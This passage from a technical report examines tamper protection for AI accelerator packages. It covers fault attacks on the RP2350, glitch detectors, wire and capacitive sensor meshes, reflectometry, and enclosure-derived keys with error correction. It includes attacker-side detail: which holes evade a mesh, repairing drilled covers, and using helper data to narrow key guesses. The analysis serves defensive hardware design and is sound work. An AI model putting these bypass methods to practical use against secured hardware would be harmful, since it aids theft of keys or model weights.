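The same kind of failure occurred in the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi designed to resist fault attacks and then offered hackers a $20,000 prize for breaking. Before the chip reads its security settings, it reads a known guard word from the fuse memory, because bad power should corrupt the word and reveal the fault. But when the power dropped just after that read, the memory kept returning the guard word, as Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency RP2350 Hacking Challenge results are in* explains, and the chip accepted the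 word's bit pattern as its settings. In Aedan Cullen's winning attack, this switched on debugging and processor cores that should have been disabled, according to Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten*.

A designer could choose the encoding so that a stale or missing value leaves the port locked, and could have the chip read the fuses several times. For HBM, the accelerator maker could connect the memory's test port only to the compute die, not to the solder balls. An attacker would then have to defeat the compute die's security before reaching the port. The manufacturer could still test the memory after assembly by sending signed commands through the compute die, but packages with a faulty compute die would be harder to diagnose.

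### Monitors, regulators and repeated checks

Glitch detectors, which are common in smart cards, are circuits on the die that raise an alarm when the voltage or clock leaves its normal range. An Nvidia patent that both 2021 papers discuss describes circuits on one supply that monitor the voltage on another, so that a dip on the monitored supply does not disable the detector. Both papers call this design promising but warn that some dips may cause faults without triggering the detector.

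The RP2350 supports that warning, because several attacks got past its detectors. Its makers concluded that the detection scheme was less effective than they had hoped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*. Raspberry Pi's hacking challenge produced five independent attacks, according to *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*, though at least one used electromagnetic pulses instead of the power supply. Raspberry Pi has since revised the chip and opened a second challenge. An accelerator maker can spend far more on detectors than the maker of a cheap microcontroller, but a successful attack on an accelerator is also worth more to the attacker.

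Another approach is to move the voltage regulator into the package, so that an attacker cannot reach its command line or its output. Encrypting the commands alone would not help, as Buhren and Krachenfels point out, because an attacker can replace the regulator. Moving regulation for the whole accelerator into the package would add heat where it is hardest to remove. At 90 per cent efficiency, a regulator delivering 1,200 watts gives off another 133 watts as heat. A small regulator that supplies only the security processor would add very little. An attacker could still cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, without touching any pin.

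Boot code can also make a single fault insufficient to bypass its checks. It can repeat each check after a random delay, count its steps to detect a skipped one, and represent "valid" and "invalid" by long patterns that differ in many bits. These measures lengthen startup slightly. Bittner and colleagues found most of them in leaked boot code for an improved version of the Tegra X1, but not in the Tegra X2.

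The AMD figures roughly indicate how much such measures would slow an attacker. The estimates below assume 1,100 independent attempts an hour, each with a 0.13 per cent chance of success.

| Defence | Average attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 42 minutes |
| A one-minute wait before the check | 770 | 13 hours |
| A detector that catches 99 per cent of successful faults and restarts the chip | 77,000 | 3 days |
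| A second check that needs its own, equally difficult fault | 590,000 | 22 days |

The last figure is in the same range as the Xbox One search, which also needed two faults. The times would be much shorter on a chip like the Tegra X2, where a tuned attack succeeded within seconds. A detector that only restarts the chip therefore delays an attacker, which might make smuggling unprofitable but would not stop a state. The detector protects a key much better if the chip erases the key after a few alarms, but then a faulty power supply could destroy an honest owner's key.

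Buhren and Krachenfels also propose limiting what a successful fault reveals. The boot code would derive the signing key from the chip's secret and a hash of the firmware it is about to run. An attacker who got past the signature check would then receive a key matching their own firmware, and no verifier would accept that key. However, every firmware update would change the key, even one that fixes no security flaw. The protection also depends on the boot code computing the hash correctly, and a second fault could disturb that step.

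## How would tamper sensors be built into the lid, underfill and substrate?

Apart from attacks through the pins, almost every attack on a finished package starts with removing or piercing part of it, such as the lid, the resin or the silicon on the back of a die. Sensors around the dies could detect that. Nobody appears to have published a full set of such sensors for an accelerator package, but engineers have been enclosing whole circuit boards in them since the 1980s.

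### Security modules wrapped in wire

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small, sealed computer that banks use to store keys and check PINs. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes how HSM enclosures developed. Early modules ran the power for the key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys, but an attacker could cut through the case instead. Manufacturers then added photocells and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable them on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products had a core of solid, opaque epoxy, which a patient attacker could still scrape away with a knife.

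In the mid-1980s, IBM's engineers wound thin nichrome wire loosely around a system called µABYSS as they embedded it in epoxy, so that milling or etching would break the wire and erase the keys. But an attacker could sandblast the epoxy slowly until the wire showed, then connect a bypass around the spot. In 2018, the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a live, battery-powered chip in the Vasco Digipass 270, a login token that relied on wires in epoxy for protection.

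IBM's next module, the 4753, replaced the wire with a membrane that had a pattern of conductive ink. Its successor, the 4758, had four overlapping zigzag conductors in a urethane sheet. IBM surrounded the sheet with a chemically similar resin, so an attacker cutting inwards could hardly find the conductors, let alone connect to them. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) notes that the 4758 monitors this mesh for short circuits, open circuits and conductivity. The module also has temperature and radiation sensors, because cold or X-rays can make memory chips keep their contents after the power goes off.

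The chapter's author and his students spent years attacking the 4758 and never found a way through its hardware, but they extracted keys and PINs by sending sequences of commands that its banking software accepted. An older module had a physical weakness that no mesh could have prevented. It had used the same master keys for years, and they had left a lasting imprint in its memory chips. When someone switched the memory back on, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys.

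IBM's later 4767 still combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors, according to *Anti Tamper Radio* (2022), by Staat and colleagues. In *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology*, Isaacs, Morris and colleagues describe a mesh that IBM developed with the materials company W. L. Gore, and conclude that it can be manufactured and is reliable in the field. They work for the two companies, but a long commercial history supports their conclusion.

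These enclosures depend on a battery to keep the sensors working while the module is unplugged. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that this limits the sensors, because a circuit that must run on very little power cannot also make very sensitive measurements. The battery also adds weight, rules out long storage and complicates shipping.

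### Which holes slip through a mesh

The spacing of a mesh's conductors determines which holes it can detect. Suppose a designer covers a surface 100 mm square with parallel tracks 0.1 mm wide, separated by gaps of 0.1 mm. The pitch, meaning the distance from the centre of one track to the centre of the next, is then 0.2 mm, or 200 micrometres. The number of tracks is

100 mm / 0.2 mm = 500

Joined end to end, they make a single track 50 metres long.

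For tracks of width *w* at pitch *p*, a straight hole can miss the copper if its diameter is less than *p* − *w*. It is certain to sever a track only if its diameter is at least *p* + *w*. A hole between these sizes always hits copper but may leave enough of the track to carry a current.

| What the hole does | 0.1 mm tracks, 0.2 mm pitch | 0.5 mm tracks, 1 mm pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Can pass between tracks | Under 0.1 mm | Under 0.5 mm |
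| Always hits a track, but may leave it connected | 0.1 to 0.3 mm | 0.5 to 1.5 mm |
| Always cuts a track | 0.3 mm or more | 1.5 mm or more |

Real devices are closer to the coarse mesh. After surveying about 30 of them, jaseg, in *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, found that most had features of 0.5 mm or larger. (Jaseg is Götte's online name.)

Even the coarse mesh would detect a hole cut in the lid for a laser microscope. The best lens in the 2020 experiments by Krachenfels and colleagues collects light at angles up to about 45 degrees from its axis. To see the die with that lens through a lid 2 mm thick, an attacker would need a hole about 4 mm wide, which would cut roughly 20 tracks of the fine mesh.

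Needles like the one Nagata and Miki describe are harder to detect, because a needle thinner than 0.1 mm could pass between the fine tracks. A second layer of parallel tracks would close these gaps if each track lay over a gap in the first layer. Crossing the layers at right angles would be less effective, because it would leave openings 0.1 mm square.

Götte and Scheuermann's 2022 paper instead proposes making up for a coarse mesh by spinning it so fast that an attacker cannot work on it. A package soldered to a board cannot spin, so it needs finer tracks or a more sensitive way to read them.

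### Resistance, capacitance, echoes and radio waves

The simplest method, described in *HSM Technology Today*, is to send a small current through the track and monitor it. A cut stops the current, and a short circuit between neighbouring tracks increases it. Thales, a defence and electronics company, sells a chip circuit block that does this. According to *Mesh Sensor*, the block monitors 16 inputs, compares each with a low and a high threshold, and detects a breach in under 100 microseconds. It works at chip temperatures up to 125 °C.

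Resistance is a poor guide if the attacker bypasses a section before cutting it. Suppose someone scrapes down to the 50-metre track and solders a wire across 10 mm of it. The total resistance falls by

10 mm / 50,000 mm = 0.02 per cent

If the mesh were one long copper trace, bypassing a short section might lower its resistance by only about 0.02 per cent. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39 per cent for each degree Celsius, so cooling by 0.05 °C would have the same effect. A designer could divide the mesh into loops one metre long, so that the same bypass would change a loop's resistance by 1 per cent. Neighbouring loops warm up together, so comparing them would help distinguish a bypass from a change in temperature.

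Capacitance sensing replaces the thin tracks with two layers of strips that cross at right angles, separated by an insulator. At each crossing, the strips form a small capacitor with

C = εA / d

where *A* is the area of overlap, *d* the distance between the strips and ε a property of the insulator. The circuit applies a changing voltage to one strip at a time and measures the charge that reaches each strip crossing it. This also gives the position of any damage. With 32 strips in each direction, the 100 mm square has 1,024 crossings, each about 3 mm wide. A 0.3 mm hole removes about 0.7 per cent of the overlap at one crossing, so the circuit has to be precise.

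Immler and colleagues based an HSM design on such measurements, using more than 30 separate traces. According to Götte and Scheuermann's review, the design could provide very strong protection, and a device can derive a key from the same measurements. However, it needs expensive analogue circuits, and it limits the area covered and the height of the parts underneath. The height limit would matter less in a package, which is only a few millimetres thick.

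Time-domain reflectometry listens for echoes. The circuit sends a sharp voltage step into a track, and part of it reflects wherever the track's impedance changes. If the impedance is *Z₀* along the track and *Z* at the disturbance, the reflected fraction is

Γ = (Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀)

A cut in the mesh gives a reflection coefficient of Γ = 1, and a short circuit gives Γ = −1. Normal bends and manufacturing variations also produce small echoes, which together form a fingerprint of the mesh. Damage adds a new echo. Signals travel about 150 mm per nanosecond in a circuit board, so the echo's delay shows roughly where the damage is.

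Speed is important because a light touch produces a weak echo. A probe on the track acts as a small capacitor *C*, and the height of its echo relative to the original step is approximately

Z₀C / (2 t_r)

where *t_r* is the time the step takes to rise. For a 50-ohm track and a probe of 1 picofarad, a step that rises in 5 nanoseconds gives an echo of 0.5 per cent, which is easy to lose in noise. A step that rises in 0.2 nanoseconds gives 12.5 per cent.

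In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, Götte and Scheuermann (2026) built a prototype that monitors meshes by time domain reflectometry and uses less than €10 of standard components. Its rise time and time resolution are both better than 200 picoseconds, 25 times better than earlier work. They used ordinary four-layer circuit boards with four meshes on each, and labelled about 120 specimens for the measurements. They attacked meshes by touching them with an oscilloscope probe and by soldering fine connections to them. A simple classifier that compared the echoes with the stored fingerprint detected these attacks with no false negatives.

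The circuit's sensitivity is also a problem. According to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), it picked up temperature changes and even tiny differences between copies of the same mesh, so it erases data only when enough successive measurements disagree with the fingerprint. Hackaday adds that a skilled attacker with custom equipment, such as a non-conductive drill bit, might still defeat it. The result is strong evidence that a cheap circuit can detect careful probing on a laboratory bench, but it provides little evidence about false alarms in a package whose temperature changes with every workload.

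Long tracks also make reflectometry difficult in a package. If the 50-metre track is copper 18 micrometres thick, its resistance is about 470 ohms, and an echo from its far end would return at less than a ten-thousandth of its original strength. Splitting it into 50 one-metre loops would let echoes keep more than 80 per cent of their strength, leaving aside other losses that grow with frequency. The monitor could check the loops in turn.

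Radio sensing can detect tampering without a mesh. A transmitter inside a metal enclosure sends out a signal that reflects off the walls and contents, and a receiver records its strength and phase at each frequency. Moving or inserting an object changes this pattern, and a large enough change triggers an alarm. Staat and colleagues proposed this for whole computers, since a mesh is costly and hard to extend to a server case. However, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points out that an attacker might build a copy of the enclosure to learn which changes go unnoticed, and that the signal must reach every part of the interior.

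Radio sensing seems badly suited to a package. A 2.4-gigahertz WiFi signal has a wavelength of 125 mm, longer than the package, so a fine needle would barely disturb it. Much higher frequencies would be more sensitive, but the dies and wiring fill most of the space the waves would have to cross.

### Where each sensor would go

A manufacturer builds the package from the bottom up, so each sensor has to go in at a particular step. The sensors in the table's second column are only concepts for an accelerator package, and the last column lists the closest thing that researchers or companies have built.

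| Surface | Possible sensor (concept only) | When the manufacturer would add it | Closest working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid | Tracks on a thin ceramic layer under the metal | Before gluing the lid on | Mesh around an HSM's circuit board |
| Side walls | A frame with tracks running around the package | Together with the lid | Mesh foil folded around an HSM's edges |
| Underfill | Electrodes between the bumps, or resin containing reflective grains | Electrodes with the interposer wiring, grains with the resin | None known |
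| Substrate | One or two extra wiring layers with a mesh | While making the substrate | Mesh in an ordinary circuit board |

The lid is the place to start, because the backside attacks come from above. A plastic mesh foil like those in HSMs would trap too much heat over the dies, which is why ceramic is the suggested material in the table. Contacts along the lid's rim would connect the mesh to a monitoring circuit inside the package. Fifty loops need 100 contacts, and lifting the lid would break them all, so the contacts could also detect the lid's removal. Because the cooler sits outside the lid, a technician could change it without causing the false alarms that affect Mosavirik and Tajik's heat-sink sensor.

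A lidless package would need its sensor in the silicon, such as a copper track buried in the back of each die. This would leave the gaps between the dies uncovered.

The side walls need little material, since a wall 2 mm high takes 10 tracks at the fine pitch, each about 400 mm long, or 4 metres in total. The joints are the weak point, because a needle could pass through an unprotected line of glue between the frame and the substrate. The designer could run contacts through the glue, too close together for a needle to fit between them. HSM makers avoid most joints by folding a single flexible sheet around the module, but a rigid lid on a rigid substrate always has a seam.

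Sensors in the underfill are furthest from use. Götte and Scheuermann's review describes a purely theoretical proposal by Kreft and Adi to mix grains that reflect radio waves into the resin around a single chip. An array of transceivers would record how the grains are distributed, and cutting the resin would change the pattern.

Such additions could also interfere with the mechanical job of the resin under the dies. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration* (Xi, Khan and colleagues) explains that the resin must flow easily enough to fill the entire gap, which is only micrometres high, and that uneven filling harms reliability. The grains would need to be much smaller than the gap and still let the resin flow well.

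Electrodes could detect missing underfill without any change to the resin itself. If the manufacturer replaced a few solder bumps with two facing pads, 50 micrometres square and 25 micrometres apart, the capacitance between them would be about 3 femtofarads with resin in the gap and 1 femtofarad without. Fingerprint readers measure changes about this small. Xi and colleagues instead propose adding tiny mechanical sensors (MEMS) to the package, because factories already mass-produce them and each one has small variations that could identify it.

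Underfill sensors also seem the least urgent. Even the plasma that Biswas and colleagues used did not reach the bumps under the dies, so a sensor there would mostly detect an attacker who had already lifted off a die. Lifting off a die would also break electrical connections that the other dies could check.

### Thousands of holes in the floor

Of the three parts, the substrate is the easiest to put a mesh in but the hardest to cover completely. Manufacturers already make substrate wiring far finer than 0.2 mm, so a mesh would only take extra layers of this wiring. But every connection to the circuit board must pass through those layers. A package 100 mm square with solder balls 1 mm apart has about 10,000 such connections. If each connection and the space around it take up 0.6 mm, only 0.4 mm remains between neighbouring rows, which is room for two tracks where an uninterrupted mesh would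 have five.

The main weakness is the package's electrical connections. An attacker could remove the package from the board and drill upwards through one of its power connections, where no sensor track can run. The package has thousands of power connections in parallel, so losing one would have little effect. The hole could be several times wider than any that could be drilled undetected through the fine mesh on top.

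A designer could offset the connections, so that each one passes through the lower mesh layer at one point, runs sideways, and passes through the upper layer at another. A straight hole along a connection would then hit a track in the other layer. However, the longer path adds resistance, and the B200 draws about 1,500 amperes. The power lost as heat is

P = I²R

so each extra microohm in the shared supply path costs 1,500² × 0.000001 = 2.25 watts. An extra 10 microohms would waste more than 22 watts and lower the supply by 15 millivolts, out of about 800.

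A designer would do better to concentrate the mesh where an attacker has something to gain. Most of the wiring in the substrate carries signals that an attacker can also tap on the circuit board. The exception would be the output of a small in-package regulator for the security processor. The designer could put two or more offset mesh layers below that output and use a coarser mesh across the rest of the substrate. The compute die could also run reflectometry on its own data lines, since a probe changes their echoes just as it changes a mesh's.

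Drilling from below requires the attacker to unsolder the package first, which cuts its power. A monitoring circuit without a battery could therefore compare the mesh with the stored fingerprint only when the package is next powered on.

### What companies offer for AI hardware

*AI Chip Enclosures*, an undated, unsigned proposal, describes a sensing layer wrapped around AI chips that nobody could penetrate, remove or reproduce without detection. It compares the layer to the seismometers that made a ban on underground nuclear tests verifiable, and says the layer's backers plan to develop it through a startup. It includes no design details or measurements.

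The London and San Francisco startup TamperSec claims in a job advertisement that its enclosures for AI hardware prevent "nanometer modifications at AI chips" and stop attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. An enclosure could do this by keeping ion beams and lasers away from the silicon, but the advertisement gives no test results. The engineers it sought would design sensor layers, conductive trace networks and shielding, lay out circuit boards for the enclosure, and test it under heat and electromagnetic interference. These duties suggest an enclosure around a circuit board or a larger unit, not sensors inside the package.

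The security company Private Machines offers protection for a complete server, the ENFORCER SRX1. HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines* calls it the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4, the highest level of the US standard for cryptographic modules. CybersecTools' directory entry *Private Machines ENFORCER SRX1* describes the certification as "ongoing", so the claim needs checking against the official register. Neither page describes the server as a product for AI accelerators.

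Payment terminals are a closer precedent for sensors at more than one scale. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes a Chip Tamper Proof* describes industry rules that require a tamper-proof case, a separate shield on any internal chip that holds card data, and shielded cables to the card reader. An accelerator maker could similarly put a fine mesh over the package and a coarser one around the tray. The tray mesh would also cover the voltage regulators and make the package's underside harder to reach.

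## Can the enclosure itself produce the secret key?

A sensor mesh protects a key only if a circuit recognises the breach and then erases the key, and an attacker can interfere with either step. *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues, 2006) describes chips that check whether their protective layer is still in place, and attackers who use a focused ion beam to force the yes-or-no signal that reports the result. The paper proposes that the chip instead measure its protective layer and compute the key from the measurement, which removes the need for both the signal and a stored key.

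The enclosure can produce the key if it works as a physical unclonable function (PUF), an object whose random manufacturing variation yields a unique secret when measured. A manufacturer can't control where each particle in a coating lands or the exact width of each copper track, so every enclosure has slightly different electrical properties. At power-on, the device measures these properties, derives a key from them and decrypts its stored secrets, such as the attestation key. If someone has drilled through the enclosure, the measurement gives a different key and the decryption fails. The device needs no battery, because the key does not exist while the power is off.

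### A coating full of random particles

The 2006 design, from Philips Research, protects a single chip. The manufacturer sprays the chip with a hard, chemically resistant aluminophosphate coating. Particles of titanium dioxide and titanium nitride make the coating opaque from infrared to ultraviolet. Comb-shaped aluminium sensors in the chip's top metal layer measure the capacitance of the coating directly above them, which also depends on the particles there.

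Each sensor sets the speed of an oscillator, and the chip counts the clock cycles that pass during 1,024 oscillations. It then calculates

(Cᵢ − C₀) / (C_ref − C₀)

where *Cᵢ* is the count for sensor *i*, *C₀* the count with no sensor connected, and *C_ref* the count for a reference sensor. Changes in temperature and supply voltage affect all three counts in similar ways and largely cancel. Tuyls and colleagues put the entropy, or unpredictability, at 6.6 bits per sensor, so about 20 sensors would hold 128 bits if the readings were perfect. They are not, and Skoric, Maubach and colleagues (2006), in *Information-theoretic analysis of coating PUFs*, warn that measurement noise can sharply reduce what a chip can extract.

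An attacker who measures the coating from outside gets different values than the chip does, because the readings depend on the particles' exact positions relative to the sensors. The attacker could still tamper with the data the chip stores to correct for noise, so the manufacturer signs that data, and the chip shuts down permanently if the signature is wrong.

The design suits a smart card better than an accelerator. In a flip-chip package the top metal layer faces the substrate, so the sensors would measure the underfill while the back of the die stayed bare. The coating also leaves the circuit board exposed.

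### A foil around the whole device

*B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) scaled the idea up to an envelope that wraps around a complete circuit board. The envelope measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and is about 0.3 mm thick. A version that covers only the top or bottom of a board followed in 2019, and its published tests are more extensive. Other groups have derived secrets from the way radio waves travel through a computer's case, as in *Enclosure-PUF* (Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte), but at package scale radio has the same problem when used to derive a key as when used as an alarm.

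Immler, Obermaier and colleagues made the 2019 cover, described in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. It is 140 mm square and 0.24 mm thick. Two layers of 16 winding copper electrodes each, with tracks and gaps 0.1 mm wide, lie between two grounded copper shields. Each electrode in one layer overlaps each electrode in the other about 1,800 times, and each pair's overlaps form one capacitor of about 50 picofarads. The cover therefore has 16 × 16 = 256 capacitors.

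The useful random variation is typically about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of each capacitor's value. To isolate it, the circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with sine waves of opposite phase and measures the current that reaches an electrode crossing both. If the two capacitances are *C* and *C* + Δ*C*, the size of the current is

I = ωV(C + ΔC) − ωVC = ωVΔC

where *V* is the height of the wave and ω its frequency in radians per second. The large common part cancels and only the difference remains. Pairing the 16 driven electrodes gives 8 × 16 = 128 differences, and each of them is one cell of the PUF.

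The team measured 115 covers. Noise was 1.7 femtofarads in a single reading and about 0.5 after averaging ten readings, which took 384 milliseconds for the whole cover. Under ideal conditions, each cell yielded 5.2 bits, or about 665 bits per cover. Neighbouring cells were partly dependent, but an attacker who knew every cell around a missing one would still face 3.1 to 3.7 bits of uncertainty about it. Two cells varied less than the rest because of a layout flaw, which the team planned to correct.

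A real device needs coarser readings than this, so the researchers divided the range into 40 intervals and recorded only which interval each cell fell in. An attacker's best guess for a cell is then right about one time in 11 (a min-entropy of 3.46 bits).

The environmental tests used one measuring board and three covers in a chamber between −20 and +60 °C. Typically no more than three to five cells behaved abnormally. The team also dried covers at 110 °C, exposed them to 90 °C at 85 per cent humidity, and repeated the cycle several times. Most values returned almost exactly to their starting levels, except in the cover's unsecured flaps. The ageing test did not include the measuring circuit.

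### Seven attacks with a drill

Immler and colleagues aimed at security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic modules, and assumed holes at least 0.3 mm wide, in line with commercial enclosures. They drilled covers in seven ways, two of which included repairing the damage.

| Damage | Cells changed, out of 128 | Min-entropy lost |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | 80 bits |
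| One 5 mm hole, four cut electrodes rejoined with fine wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| One 0.3 mm hole, two cut electrodes rejoined | 8 | 28 bits |

A hole damages many cells because it cuts at least one electrode in each layer, which spoils every cell that uses either electrode. This affects at least 23 cells, made up of 16 along one electrode pair and 8 along the crossing electrode, less the one they share. The measured damage was often greater, with one hole changing 47 cells and another changing all but one.

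The researchers repaired the 5 mm hole under easier conditions than a real attacker would face. They had opened the chip underneath beforehand, left out the heat sink, and rejoined the inner electrodes before mounting the cover. But they lacked the tools to patch the hole with a piece cut from another cover, an attack they considered plausible. X-ray images showed the tracks clearly but gave no information about the capacitances.

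The device has defences besides the key. It checks every electrode for breaks before reading the cells, and the team had to switch this check off to study the unrepaired holes. A separate measurement of total capacitance revealed both repaired holes. But these checks are alarms, and if an attacker can interfere with the circuit that evaluates them, the key is the only defence left.

### When error correction repairs the hole

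No two readings of a cover are identical, and a key with one wrong bit is useless, so the device needs error correction. In the factory it picks a random secret, encodes it as a codeword *C*, a string with enough redundancy to survive errors, and stores helper data

W = C ⊕ X

where *X* is the list of cell readings. At each power-on it takes a new reading *X′* and computes *W* ⊕ *X′*. Cells that have not changed cancel and give back the right parts of the codeword. Cells that have changed give errors, which the decoder removes. The decoder has no way to tell whether an error came from warm weather or from a drill.

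Suppose the cover has *n* = 128 cells, the code corrects up to *t* wrong ones, and a drill alters *k*. If noise spoils a further *e* cells, the device recovers its key by itself whenever

k + e ≤ t

An attacker can make *e* very small by working at the temperature of the original factory reading, so the key is lost only if the damage alone exceeds *t*.

A laboratory attacker who can read the intact cells and the helper data may not need the device to recover the key. The attacker knows which cells the drill spoiled, and missing values in known places are easier to restore than errors in unknown ones. If a code corrects any *t* errors, its codewords differ from each other in at least 2*t* + 1 places, so only one codeword fits when 2*t* places are blank. If the drill spoiled *k* cells, the attacker has to guess only *k* − 2*t* of them, at about 11 tries each.

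| Damage | *k* | Tries if *t* = 5 | Tries if *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | 23 | 11¹³, about 35 trillion | 11³, about 1,300 |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 11⁸, about 200 million | 1 |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | 1 | 1, and the device recovers the key by itself |

At a billion tries a second, 35 trillion tries take about ten hours. The 80 bits of lost min-entropy therefore overstate the protection, because an attacker can use the helper data to recover much of what was lost. These are estimates for a generic code, not measurements of the cover, but they show how much the protection depends on *t*.

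*t* = 5 is probably also too low. Immler's team based its 500-unit-wide intervals on a temperature drift of less than 130 units in a representative group of cells. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, analysed temperature data from the same project and found drifts of up to 1,500 units at 60 °C, with most cells within 700. A drift of 700 always moves a cell into another interval. Covering the full temperature range would therefore require correcting many more cells, which would let larger holes go undetected.

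One remedy is a code that corrects only small errors, on the theory that warmth shifts a cell into the next interval while drilling shifts it much further. That helps against crude damage, but a careful repair also leaves small errors, which the code would correct.

### Treating the attacker as an eavesdropper

Garb and colleagues borrow a model from communication theory. In 1975 Aaron Wyner studied a sender whose message reaches the intended receiver over one channel and an eavesdropper over a noisier one. He showed that the sender can keep a message secret without any shared key, at a rate of up to

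C_S = max [ I(A; B) − I(A; E) ]

*A* is what the sender transmits, *B* is what the receiver gets and *E* is what the eavesdropper gets. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the maximum is over the ways of choosing *A*. For an enclosure, *A* is the codeword, *B* is the version that the device recovers at power-on, with errors from noise and temperature, and *E* is the version available after drilling, which also has errors from the drilling.

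The researchers used polar codes, which combine the 128 cells so that some positions in the code become very reliable and others almost useless. They simulated both channels and sorted the positions accordingly. Positions that even the device reads badly hold a fixed value. Positions that an attacker could still read after drilling hold random filler. The rest, which the device reads well and the attacker reads badly, carry the protected part of the secret. They measure what the attacker still doesn't know by the entropy

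H_att = −Σᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s) log₂ pᵢ(s)

where *pᵢ(s)* is the probability, given what the attacker can see, that position *i* holds the value *s*. (The published formula has a single sum over error rates. That could give at most 0.53 bits per position, far too little for the reported result, so the double sum is presumably what they computed.)

With eight intervals per cell, 102 positions were reliable enough to use, which gave a secret of 102 × 3 = 306 bits. An attacker could read 22 of the positions and faced 100 bits of uncertainty about the other 80. At 20 °C, the simulated device failed to recover its key one to four times in a million. The design gives up some security for reliability. Accepting a 5 per cent error rate per position would have raised the attacker's uncertainty to 163 bits. The code works between 5 and 35 °C, a much narrower range than the one the cover was tested over.

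These figures come from simulated damage by an unrepaired hole of 0.25 to 0.3 mm. No code can protect the key against an attack that does much less damage, because an attacker who reads the intact cells correctly is missing at most the contents of the damaged ones. With eight intervals, that is 3 bits per damaged cell, so the hole has to disturb at least 34 cells for the attacker to be missing 100 bits. Some of the drilled covers easily exceeded 34, but the guaranteed minimum of 23 gives at most 69 bits, and the repaired hole that changed 8 cells gives at most 24.

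In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculate that 128-bit security in a practical scenario takes at least 459 cells with eight intervals each. That is more than three times as many cells as the cover has. They show that 1,400 cells are enough if the attacker loses 18 per cent of the digital readings, or 36 per cent of the analogue ones. They also prove that earlier helper-data schemes could not reach the required security without leaking part of the secret.

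### Once the device has its key

The key has to exist somewhere while the device uses it. Tuyls and colleagues would create it in registers only when needed and then delete it, which leaves an attacker little time to find it. This would be awkward on an accelerator because rebuilding the key is slow. Averaging the readings took 0.4 seconds on the 2019 prototype, before any error correction, and a complete rebuild with more averaging could take a second or more. An accelerator that signs statements often would probably keep the key in memory instead. Laser techniques that read registers through the back of a die could reach it there if the attacker got past the cover, so the device still needs continuous sensing while it runs.

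How much an attacker gains by defeating one enclosure depends on what its key protects. If the key only decrypts firmware that every device shares, defeating one enclosure exposes the firmware for all of them. Petrie and Aarne see this weakness in relying on encrypted firmware. Using the key to protect a secret unique to the device, such as its attestation key, limits the loss to one unit. Immler and colleagues go further and combine the cover's key with a secret inside the chip, so that the device's identity depends on both.

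Re-enrolment is a less obvious risk. Both teams mention that a device can take a new reference reading in the field, for example after ageing or transport. An adversarial owner who can trigger this at will could drill a little, let error correction absorb the damage, re-enrol, and drill again. To prevent this, the device would have to refuse a new reading without a signed instruction from someone other than the owner.

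### Shrinking the cover to the size of a package

A lid 100 mm square has about half the area of the 2019 cover, and at the same density it would hold only 65 cells. But the cells can be smaller, and with 32 electrodes in each direction the lid would have 1,024 crossings and 512 cells. A cell's random variation grows with the square root of its number of overlaps, so reducing the overlaps from 1,800 to about 240 would reduce the variation from 30 femtofarads to 11. If the noise stayed at 0.5 femtofarads, each cell would still yield about 3.8 bits under ideal conditions, and the lid would hold more entropy than the larger cover.

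However, a finer grid makes the key safer only if its readings are also steadier, because drill damage grows with the number of electrodes while temperature errors grow with the number of cells. A hole in the finer grid would spoil at least 16 + 32 − 1 = 47 cells, about twice as many as in the coarser grid, but temperature would disturb about 20 cells, four times as many. An ordinary code that corrects 20 errors also lets an attacker fill in 40 missing cells, which leaves only 7 to guess instead of 13.

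Steady readings are hard to get from a cover on top of an accelerator. The lid may be well above 35 °C when the device restarts after heavy work, and hotter over the compute dies than over the memory, whereas the test chamber warmed each cover evenly. Because the device derives its key only at startup, it could first let the lid cool, or warm it with dummy calculations, until it reached a standard temperature. The cover's design puts the heat sink inside the enclosure, which is not an option at 1,200 watts.

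Soldering is probably a bigger obstacle. After the manufacturer seals the package, it is soldered to the circuit board in an oven at well over 200 °C, but the ageing tests stopped at 110 °C. If soldering bends the lid or shifts its layers, a key enrolled in the packaging factory would be lost before the product was finished. Enrolling the key after soldering avoids this, but then the package travels to the board maker without the protection that is the main reason for sealing it so early.

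The measuring circuit also has to go somewhere in the package. The B-TREPID project built a measuring chip about 5 mm on a side that reads 16 cells at once, though less accurately than the larger laboratory circuit. On one of the B200's compute dies, it would take up about 3 per cent of the area and sit next to logic whose heavy current could disturb the readings. The die could read the lid before switching that logic on. Putting the circuit in a separate chiplet would save the area and avoid the noise, but the chiplet would then have to send the key, or anything it decrypts, over a die-to-die link that current accelerators are not known to encrypt.

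## Can a sealed package shed a kilowatt of heat?

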